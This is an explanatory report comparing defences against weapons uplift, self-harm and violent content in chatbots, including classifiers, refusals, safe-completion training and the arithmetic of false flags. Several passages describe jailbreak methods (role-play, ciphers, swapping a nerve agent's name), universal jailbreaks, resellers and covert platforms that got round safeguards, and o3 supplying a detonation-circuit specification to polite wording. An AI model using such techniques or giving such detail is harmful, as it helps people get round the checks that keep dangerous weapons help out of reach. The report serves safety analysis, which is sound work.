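# Whether different harm categories need different defences in AI systems

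## The three harm categories and the three kinds of defence

A small share of what people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could get someone hurt. The companies that develop these models therefore restrict some kinds of output, including help with weapons, encouragement of suicide or self-injury, and some writing about violence. They train the model to decline such requests, add separate automated filters, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Whether one combination of these defences can work for every kind of harm is an open question. A defence that suits weapons may fail a person in crisis, but a separate defence for every harm means more systems to build, test and update.

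### What each category covers

*Weapons uplift* is help from a model that makes someone more able to build or use a weapon, here mainly a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. The comparison is with what the person could have done without the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an uplift scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). Biology experts who worked mostly with a version with its safeguards removed gave a median score of 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time.

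A request for a mustard gas recipe is a clear example of the category, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) pairs it with a request for a mustard recipe, which only sounds similar. Real harmless requests can resemble harmful ones much more closely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses two examples to explain why good and bad purposes are hard to tell apart in biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

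*Self-harm support* is model output that encourages, plans or enables suicide or self-injury. The term excludes supportive care for someone at risk, though both can start from the same opening message. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from seeking self-harm methods or ways to hide self-injury from others. A teenager who asks how to hide an injury from a parent is asking for self-harm support, while a parent who asks what signs a teenager might be hiding needs much of the same information for the opposite purpose. An answer can also fail without giving any instructions. Anthropic counted it as a weakness when its model acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even in a reply that discouraged self-harm.

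*Violent content* is text about violence, from fiction and history to extremist propaganda, threats and attack planning. Most of it is legitimate, because the term names a subject, while the other two categories are named for harms. Developers restrict requests for a threatening letter to a real neighbour, but not a novelist's request for one in a story, even though the two letters could be identical. An earlier Anthropic policy barred users from depicting graphic violence, whereas the current one bars promoting, trivialising or glorifying it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, renamed its "violence" test "gore" in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to separate bloody description from requests for help with violent acts.

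Most of the published evidence on weapons concerns biology. In Anthropic's set of tests for catastrophic weapons, every automated test is about viruses, genetic material or viral protein shells, and chemistry is tested only in sessions with human experts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers recently strengthened protections on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. Findings about "weapons safeguards" are therefore usually about biology safeguards, and applying them to nuclear or even chemical weapons is partly a guess.

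Guns and ordinary explosives don't fit neatly into the three categories. Anthropic's policy lists them in the same section as biological and nuclear weapons, but the damage from a home-made bomb is local, the knowledge is older and easier to find, and the person asking may already have a target in mind. Such a request often resembles attack planning as much as it does a weapons programme. Conventional weapons therefore fall between weapons uplift and violent content, and a developer has to decide which set of defences should cover them.

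### The path of a request

A student, a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make a weapon could ask a chatbot why a laboratory culture of a respiratory virus keeps failing. Help with such a question is usually called "dual-use", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this kind of troubleshooting as an example of what the company restricts for ordinary users.

*Capability removal* happens while the developer is building the model, months before anyone asks the question. It makes the model unable to give certain help, either by filtering documents out of its training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase what the model has already learned. If removal worked perfectly for virology, the later stages would have nothing dangerous to catch on this question, but also little useful to pass on. Removal is the only one of the three defences designed to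 hold when a developer releases the model for anyone to download and run, since whoever runs the copy can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Bengio and colleagues report early signs that data filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapon development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

Before the model reads a user's message, it reads a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the company running the product places ahead of every conversation. This layer is easy to add. Anthropic ran the same harmful requests against Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt of its consumer product. With the prompt, the share of harmless responses to single requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.34%. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately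 throughout rose from 60% to 94%, with wide margins of error (14 and 7 points). Other businesses that build products on the model write their own system prompts or use none, so their users may not get this layer.

The model then composes an answer. A *trained refusal* is a tendency to decline certain requests, which the developer trains into the model. The model can instead give a *safe response*, which serves the legitimate part of a request and leaves out the harmful part. For the virus question, it might explain in general terms why cell cultures fail but give no help with the particular virus. The published scores for refusals and safe responses mostly measure this stage alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic run many of those tests with the later safeguards switched off.

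An *external classifier* is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those a policy restricts. OpenAI describes two arrangements for Astra:

- For higher-risk uses, small classifiers read the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, while it is still writing. (A classifier of this kind is a *probe*.) If the pattern suggests that harmful content is on its way, the text on the user's screen pauses. A second check then examines the content itself, and either blocks the answer or lets it resume.
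- For all conversations, a fast classifier determines only whether the topic is biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with two-stage classifiers. A blocked request can still get an answer through a *fallback*. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and the user gets that model's answer.

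The last stage happens after the conversation. OpenAI can send accounts that trip its biology, chemistry or cybersecurity thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The company may then watch the account more closely, apply a stricter refusal boundary, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company may also notify law enforcement of egregious biological misuse. A flag alone is weak evidence, and Anthropic tells users that meeting a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The vaccine researcher in the example can also seek *verified access*, in which the developer checks a user's identity and purpose and then loosens the safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Fable 5.1, but more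 permissive safeguards for vetted users.

The fast topic classifier in OpenAI's system covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a conversation about suicide doesn't reach the stages that follow it. For self-harm and violence, the company describes a safeguard called safety context, which gathers warning signs from across conversations because often no single message reveals the user's intent.

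Developers stack these layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses, a strategy called defence-in-depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. If the model wrongly answers one harmful request in ten, and the classifier misses one in ten of those, about one in a hundred gets through. But if the same disguise gets requests past both, the figure stays close to one in ten. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Separate training may not be enough against a determined attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers got through several layers with attacks built to break each one.

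### Mistakes and attacks

Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a legitimate request that a safeguard flags, and declining such a request is *over-refusal*. A *false negative* is a harmful request that gets through. Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other, as a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio illustrates. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly halving the misses. But the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so false positives rose from 1% to nearly 5%. Some misses are more serious than others, since answers that are not refusals can vary a good deal in how much they help. These percentages also don't show the mix of mistakes in real use, where harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate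 filter can flag mostly innocent people.

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. Some are crude, such as odd capitalisation or an enormously long message. Others wrap the request in a role-play or a cipher, or replace the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word. Developers worry most about a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most restricted questions in a domain, because an attacker who has one can keep asking. An early Anthropic contest required a single technique to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

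*Red-teaming* means asking people or other AI systems to attack the defences before real attackers do. Its results depend heavily on how much time and inside information the attackers get, so a test that finds no jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. Before the release of GPT-5.6, four private firms tested its safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with detailed access to the safeguards' workings, still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected to find more.

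### One defence or several

On one view, a single well-trained model with one general safety layer should handle every category. The categories already share many defences. The system prompt that helped Fable 5.1 with suicide also helped it with biological weapons and child safety. OpenAI credits its robustness training for Astra's high refusal rates against jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* describes the cybersecurity safeguards as the familiar combination of refusals, classifiers and later detection. Extra systems also take effort to maintain, since OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers again for each model. A message's category can also be unclear. Someone who asks about a poison may be suicidal or planning a murder, and several narrow detectors could each classify the message as belonging to another detector's category.

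The opposing view is that each category needs its own design, because success means something different in each. OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that an attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps. On that assumption, one bad answer matters less, and frequent refusals and bans help by slowing the attacker down. Little of this applies to a suicidal user, for whom one bad answer may be enough to cause harm and a ban could cut off a conversation that was helping. Violent content is also hard to filter because the same passage may be fine in a novel but dangerous when sent to someone, and a filter that processes only the passage cannot distinguish the two cases.

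OpenAI uses the same monitor design for cybersecurity as for biology and chemistry, which is evidence that different harm categories can share a defence. But both are technical fields where the main concern is a capable attacker, so this is weak evidence that a shared monitor would also work for self-harm or fiction.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "different", which can mean three things. Two categories may need different *mechanisms*, as when a probe guards against weapons help and a record of warning signs across conversations guards against self-harm. They may share a mechanism but need different *thresholds* for when it acts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every biology question, then changed the threshold weeks later but kept the same kind of classifier. Or they may share both mechanism and threshold and need only a different *action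 after a flag*. Falling back to a less capable model makes sense for virology because that model knows less virology. It would do little for a user in despair, since the danger doesn't come from the model's scientific ability, and a less capable model may well give a worse answer.

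## How base rates, legitimate use and severity set the right response

Two harm categories may need different thresholds, or different responses to a flag, if they differ in how often flagged requests are really harmful or in how serious each kind of mistake is. Weapons, self-harm and violent fiction differ so much in these respects that a flagged request can warrant a refusal in one category and an ordinary answer in another, even when the flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

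### How many flags are correct

Suppose a classifier reads every exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) and flags some of them. Harmful exchanges contribute flags at the base rate times the detection rate, which is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches. Legitimate exchanges make up the rest of the traffic, and they contribute flags at the false-positive rate. So:

share of flags that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

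Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Assuming that 1 exchange in 10 million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a classifier that catches 95% of these attempts would still produce mostly false flags. We can take its false-positive rate to be 0.05%, the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues flagged with their final system. (That share includes correct flags, but harmful exchanges are so rare here that this makes almost no difference.) In 10 million exchanges, the classifier would flag about 5,000 legitimate ones and, on average, 0.95 harmful ones, so only about 1 flag in 5,300 would be correct. Catching every harmful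 exchange would hardly change this. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10 million.

The 0.05% is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If 1 exchange in 100 is about biology and all the false flags occur in those exchanges, the rate for biology exchanges is 5%.

For self-harm, OpenAI estimates from its own analysis of ChatGPT use that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 at-risk users in every million. If a classifier had a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag 1,350 of them, along with 9,985 other users. About 12% of the flags would be correct, roughly 600 times the share for weapons, even though the classifier assumed here has a lower detection rate and a higher false-positive rate.

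The two results are only loosely comparable because the weapons result counts exchanges and the self-harm result counts users. Counting messages instead of users changes the self-harm result considerably. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that base rate, with the same assumed accuracy, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

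The weapons base rate is a guess with little evidence behind it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an accidental test. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors were rating and testing its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the roughly 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with possible dual uses.

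A base rate of 1 in 10 million would have produced about 13 real attempts. This assumed rate may therefore be too high. However, Sonnet 5 could have missed some attempts, and contractors doing paid tasks are not typical users. At a rate of 1 in 100 million, there would be about 53,000 false flags for every true one.

Even a full investigation may not settle whether a flag was correct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of worrying biology research, including work to better adapt bird flu viruses to mammals. The company banned accounts in these cases, but it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

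### When a flag justifies a block

Let P be the probability that a flagged request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and H the harm of answering a bad one. Answering costs P × H on average, and blocking costs (1 − P) × B. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

P > B ÷ (B + H)

If B is 1, then H is the number of wrongly blocked users whose combined harm equals that of one bad answer. Suppose H is 1,000,000 for weapons. The threshold is then about one in a million, and the chance that a weapons flag is correct is far higher, at 190 in a million. Blocking is right even though almost every flag is false, because wrongly blocking 5,300 users does much less harm than the one bad answer prevented.

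This example of a filter for violent content uses assumed numbers throughout. One exchange in 100,000 is a real threat or real attack planning. The filter reacts to violent wording, so it catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of everything else, mostly fiction and history. It produces about 5,600 false flags for every true one, nearly the same ratio as the weapons classifier, but the smaller harm alone changes the decision. If H is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, more than five times the probability that the flag is correct, so the model should answer.

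Severity also varies within a category. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology questions into three sets: a very narrow one that models should refuse for all general users, a dual-use set that verified scientists should be able to access, and a broad one that models should always answer. H is enormous for the first set and close to zero for the last, so a single threshold for all biology questions would be wrong for at least one set.

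The rule does not work for self-harm. Suppose H is 10. This is an average over many answers to people at risk, most of which would not change what happened next, and not the value of a life. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A self-harm flag is correct 12% of the time, so under the rule the developer should refuse.

That conclusion depends on a hidden assumption, that blocking costs nothing when the flag is correct. This is roughly true of someone trying to make a weapon. But someone who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, perhaps before telling anyone else, may take a refusal as one more rejection, and the chance to point them towards help is lost. Call this harm R. Blocking now costs (1 − P) × B + P × R, and as long as R is smaller than H the threshold becomes

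P > B ÷ (B + H − R)

If R is 6, the threshold rises to 20%, and the 12% flag no longer justifies a refusal. If refusing does as much harm as a bad answer, refusal is never the better choice, however high the classifier's confidence.

### Choosing among five actions

A model that can only answer or refuse has two poor options for someone at risk. In practice there are at least five:

- *Answer* the question as asked.
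- *Answer with support*, adding concern for the user and details of where to get help.
- *Redirect*, giving something useful in place of what the user asked for. This could be a conversation about what has happened, a safe response on the general science, or a fallback to a weaker model.
- *Refuse*.
- *Escalate* to a person, who may review the account or try to get help to the user.

The table lists an assumed loss for each action, where wrongly refusing one request counts as a loss of 1. The averages use the probabilities calculated above, 12% for self-harm and about 1 in 5,300 for weapons.

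| Action | Self-harm: not at risk | Self-harm: at risk | Self-harm: average | Weapons: legitimate | Weapons: attacker | Weapons: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 10 | 1.2 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 190 |
| Answer with support | 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 190 |
| Redirect | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 2.4 |
| Refuse | 1 | 6 | 1.6 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Escalate | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 100 | 5.0 |

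For self-harm, answering with support has the lowest average loss. Redirecting becomes better once the probability of risk passes about 17%, and escalating becomes best above about 80%. Refusing is never best, because redirecting is better both for users at risk and for everyone else. If every loss in the at-risk column were a hundred times larger, escalating would be the best response to a flag with a 12% probability of risk, but refusing would still be worse than redirecting.

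Refusing is the best response to weapons requests. Adding supportive language to an answer doesn't help, because an attacker learns just as much from the protocol. Redirecting is nearly as good as refusing, and would be better if the substitute answer did less than about 0.4% of the harm of a full one.

Whether a fallback meets that standard depends on how capable the weaker model is. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's classifiers confined the researcher to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. Opus 5, Fable 5's fallback for biology, is much stronger. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft covered the central hypothesis, experimental design and dosing.

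### Persistent attackers and long projects

An attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each try has a 5% chance of success (q), an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries and a 92% chance in 50. A good classifier makes q much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that people paid to attack their final system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, which puts q at about 5 in a million. At that rate, an attacker would have a 0.5% chance of success after 1,000 tries, 5% after 10,000 and 40% after 100,000.

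The estimate of q is very uncertain because it rests on one success. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 in a million, and at the upper end 10,000 tries would have about a one in four chance of at least one success. The tries also aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises q, while a developer who notices them and bans the account reduces n. A ban can help only briefly, though. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days.

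The formula also applies to people who aren't attacking the system. If a model has a 5% chance of mishandling each message from someone in crisis, it has a 64% chance of giving at least one bad reply in a 20-message conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, a user who sends 50 has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once, so banning people after one flag would remove many innocent users.

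A second independent flag from the weapons classifier above would raise the probability of harm from 0.02% to about 27%, well above the roughly 0.4% at which escalating becomes better than refusing in the table. But a vaccine researcher's flags are not independent, because the same work sets off the classifier every day. Repeated flags are therefore a good reason to have a person review the account, but not to ban it automatically.

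How much output the harm requires also matters. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious only if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. An attacker who needs eight separate answers, and has a 50% chance of getting each, will get all eight on the first attempt only 0.4% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection.

Anthropic assesses its models' weapons capabilities on long, multi-step tasks for a similar reason: the processes involved are prone to failure and have many bottlenecks. Long projects also give an AI developer more chances to notice them. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A group in Yemen developing guided missiles reduced the risk of being noticed by splitting its work across sessions, so that no single session showed its full purpose.

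Self-harm and threats may need only a single reply, so action against the account comes too late and more depends on the first answer.

### How severe weapons help is

The figure of 1,000,000 for H assumes that a model's help makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of this for beginners. In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading mid-2025 models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the participants received no laboratory training except in safety.

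Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth), 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

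That range includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

People disagree about why the effect was so small. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that the models often gave bad advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans document from the transcripts and lab notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments before joining them. The original analysis credited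 56 people in the model group with requesting the right ones, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But the 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice wouldn't necessarily bring everyone up to 41%.

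Models help beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the laboratory trial. Such scores poorly predicted what beginners could do at a laboratory bench in 2025.

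Some biosecurity researchers think relying on that gap would be a mistake. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, although making an explosive takes different skills from growing a virus.

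Developers now treat their strongest models as dangerous enough to need safeguards. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but treats the model as if it could. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for a notable score. But testers also found quantities in its answers that were wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch such errors, which suggests that H is larger when the person asking already has some training.

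Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its next threshold, for help with novel weapons. According to The Next Web, that threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" such an effort, and now covers only one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model can therefore fall short of the threshold and still give significant help, which the company accepts its models may already do. Other developers have reached similar positions. Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, a model it has since replaced, as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but at the alert level before it.

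H should count only the harm that a block would prevent. The covert platform for virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse. When an attacker can do that, a refusal prevents only the additional harm that Claude's help would have enabled beyond the other model's.

### When the loss cannot be estimated

One objection to this arithmetic is that the figure of 1,000,000 is invented. A deliberate pandemic might kill thousands of people or hundreds of millions, and there is no record of past cases to average. Worse, if H is large enough, the threshold falls below the probability that even the most innocuous request is harmful, and the rule justifies blocking everything, including the mustard recipe.

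One reply is that we can decide whether to block flagged requests without knowing H precisely. With the weapons classifier above, blocking a flagged exchange is right whenever H is more than about 5,300 times B. Blocking unflagged exchanges as well is right only when H is more than about 200 million times B. Between these limits, the best policy is to block only the flagged exchanges. Both limits depend on the base rate. If real attempts were a hundred times rarer, the limits would rise to about 530,000 and 20 billion, and an H of 1,000,000 would still fall between them, though close to the lower one.

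Forecasts also allow a crude check on H, which should reflect the expected harm added by one bad answer, not the size of the whole catastrophe. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the results of the laboratory trial, but rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which models raised success fivefold.

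Suppose unprotected models would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. At $1 trillion per outbreak, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. If people have 100 billion exchanges with models in a year and 1 in 10 million is a real attempt, there are 10,000 real attempts, and each bad answer costs $400,000 on average. If a wrongly blocked request costs $1, H is 400,000, which is well inside the range where blocking flagged requests is right.

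The forecasts are very uncertain. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, and scaling the estimate in proportion gives an H between about 7,000 and 1.3 million. Blocking is still worthwhile across that whole range, but the lower end is close to the limit. H would be higher if a pandemic cost far more than $1 trillion, which it could. B could also be higher if the blocked user is working on a vaccine. With B at 100 instead of 1, H would have to exceed about 530,000 before blocking was worthwhile.

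The objection applies more strongly to the decision about how strict to make the classifier. If a developer could raise detection from 95% to 99% by letting false positives rise from 0.05% to 0.5%, the change would be worthwhile at the assumed base rate only if H were more than about 1.1 million. The forecasts above give values of H both above and below that threshold, so they can support having a weapons classifier without settling how much ordinary biology it should block.

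## Trained refusals and safe responses

The model writes an answer before a classifier can stop it from reaching the user, and the model's training largely determines whether that answer helps, declines or does something in between. This training matters most outside biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where OpenAI, for example, runs fewer filters to back up the model.

### How developers train a refusal

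In the first and longest stage of its training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After this stage, it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If a user asks for bomb instructions, it continues the text plausibly, which might mean giving the instructions.

Developers then usually train the model in two further stages, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects requests with ideal answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. Some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Others pair a harmless request on the same subject with a full answer, because a model trained only on refusals to requests that mention poison may learn to refuse anything about poison.

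In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers to many requests, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Another AI model can make some of these choices instead. OpenAI has also split its policies into individual clauses and scored answers against each one, which gives more precise feedback than a single verdict.

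Examples and scores show the model where the boundary lies, but not the reason for it. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy:

1. The developer attaches the relevant policy to a request, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, judges the answers, and the developer discards the unsafe ones.
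4. The developer takes the policy out of the request and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

The finished model can then apply the policy without having the text in front of it.

o3 had learned to judge the user's purpose, but Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a small change of tone changed its judgement. A user asked for the electrical details of a circuit that would set off a firework composition from a distance. Nothing in the request suggested a bad purpose, and o3 supplied a full specification. When the user asked for the same details in blunter words, starting with "Tell me how", o3 refused outright. Someone with a bad purpose could therefore get the specification by wording the request as an engineer would.

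### Scoring the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI introduced *safe-completion training* with GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer no longer scores whether the model correctly refused, but how safe and how useful its answer is. During fine-tuning, the model learns three kinds of response instead of two: a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The final reward is

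reward = h × s

An answer can earn a high h either by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a safer alternative.

Some made-up scores for the firework question show the effect. A full specification might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains which safety standards apply and where to find the manufacturer's figures might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to write such answers. GPT-5 did roughly this when it declined to give the specification, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

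When the scores are multiplied, a model can gain reward by giving up a little safety for a lot of helpfulness. An answer with slightly too much detail that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.72, which beats a fully safe answer that scores less than 0.72 for helpfulness. That trade-off may be reasonable for a question about car theft, but not for one about a nerve agent. The developer can rule it out only by giving a safety score of 0 to any answer that contains a useful detail. Yuan and colleagues give 0 to severe or definite violations and intermediate scores to borderline ones, and a separate written policy defines violations for each category of request. The categories can therefore share a training method, but they need different rules.

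OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. Under the old policy, the model refused anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. Under the new one, it should refuse if the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A user who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of commonly known methods. But if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else.

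That last rule would be a mistake for self-harm, where a refusal can itself do harm.

### How well safe completions work

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons, using about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. One was a controlled experiment with two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in safety training and in many other ways.

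In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among the malicious requests, safety fell slightly for illicit wrongdoing, which the researchers attributed to less severe failures. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 points on malicious ones, though GPT-5's greater capability may explain some of the difference.

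The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But the scale gives a flat refusal 1 point and a reply with some safety education 2, so a model trained to add such advice gains a point almost automatically. The human reviewers' judgements are better evidence because the reviewers saw neither OpenAI's policy nor the models' names. On a sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal version's.

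For weapons, the severity of a failure matters as much as its frequency. Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 biology prompts, many of which could be dangerous to answer in full detail. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, however, the safe-completion model gave safe answers no more often than the refusal model and was only about half a point more helpful. This cleaner evidence suggests that safe completions mainly help legitimate biologists, with a smaller benefit in making failures less severe.

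The paper reports results for four harm categories: illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and sensitive personal information. Self-harm is not one of them, and violent writing could appear only as part of another category. The case for safe responses to people at risk therefore needs other evidence.

### What developers ask for in each category

The detailed policies behind this training are internal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publish broader accounts of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution and trains its models towards the values in it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*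 (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the updated Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue.

Refusals come closest to being absolute for mass-casualty weapons. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists weapons of mass destruction among the company's red lines, along with terrorism and serious violence, and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged a year later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules of this kind, which neither users nor businesses can override, from defaults that they can adjust. A good reason given in conversation should therefore not change the response to the most dangerous requests. A researcher who needs the refused information has to get it through verified access or from another source.

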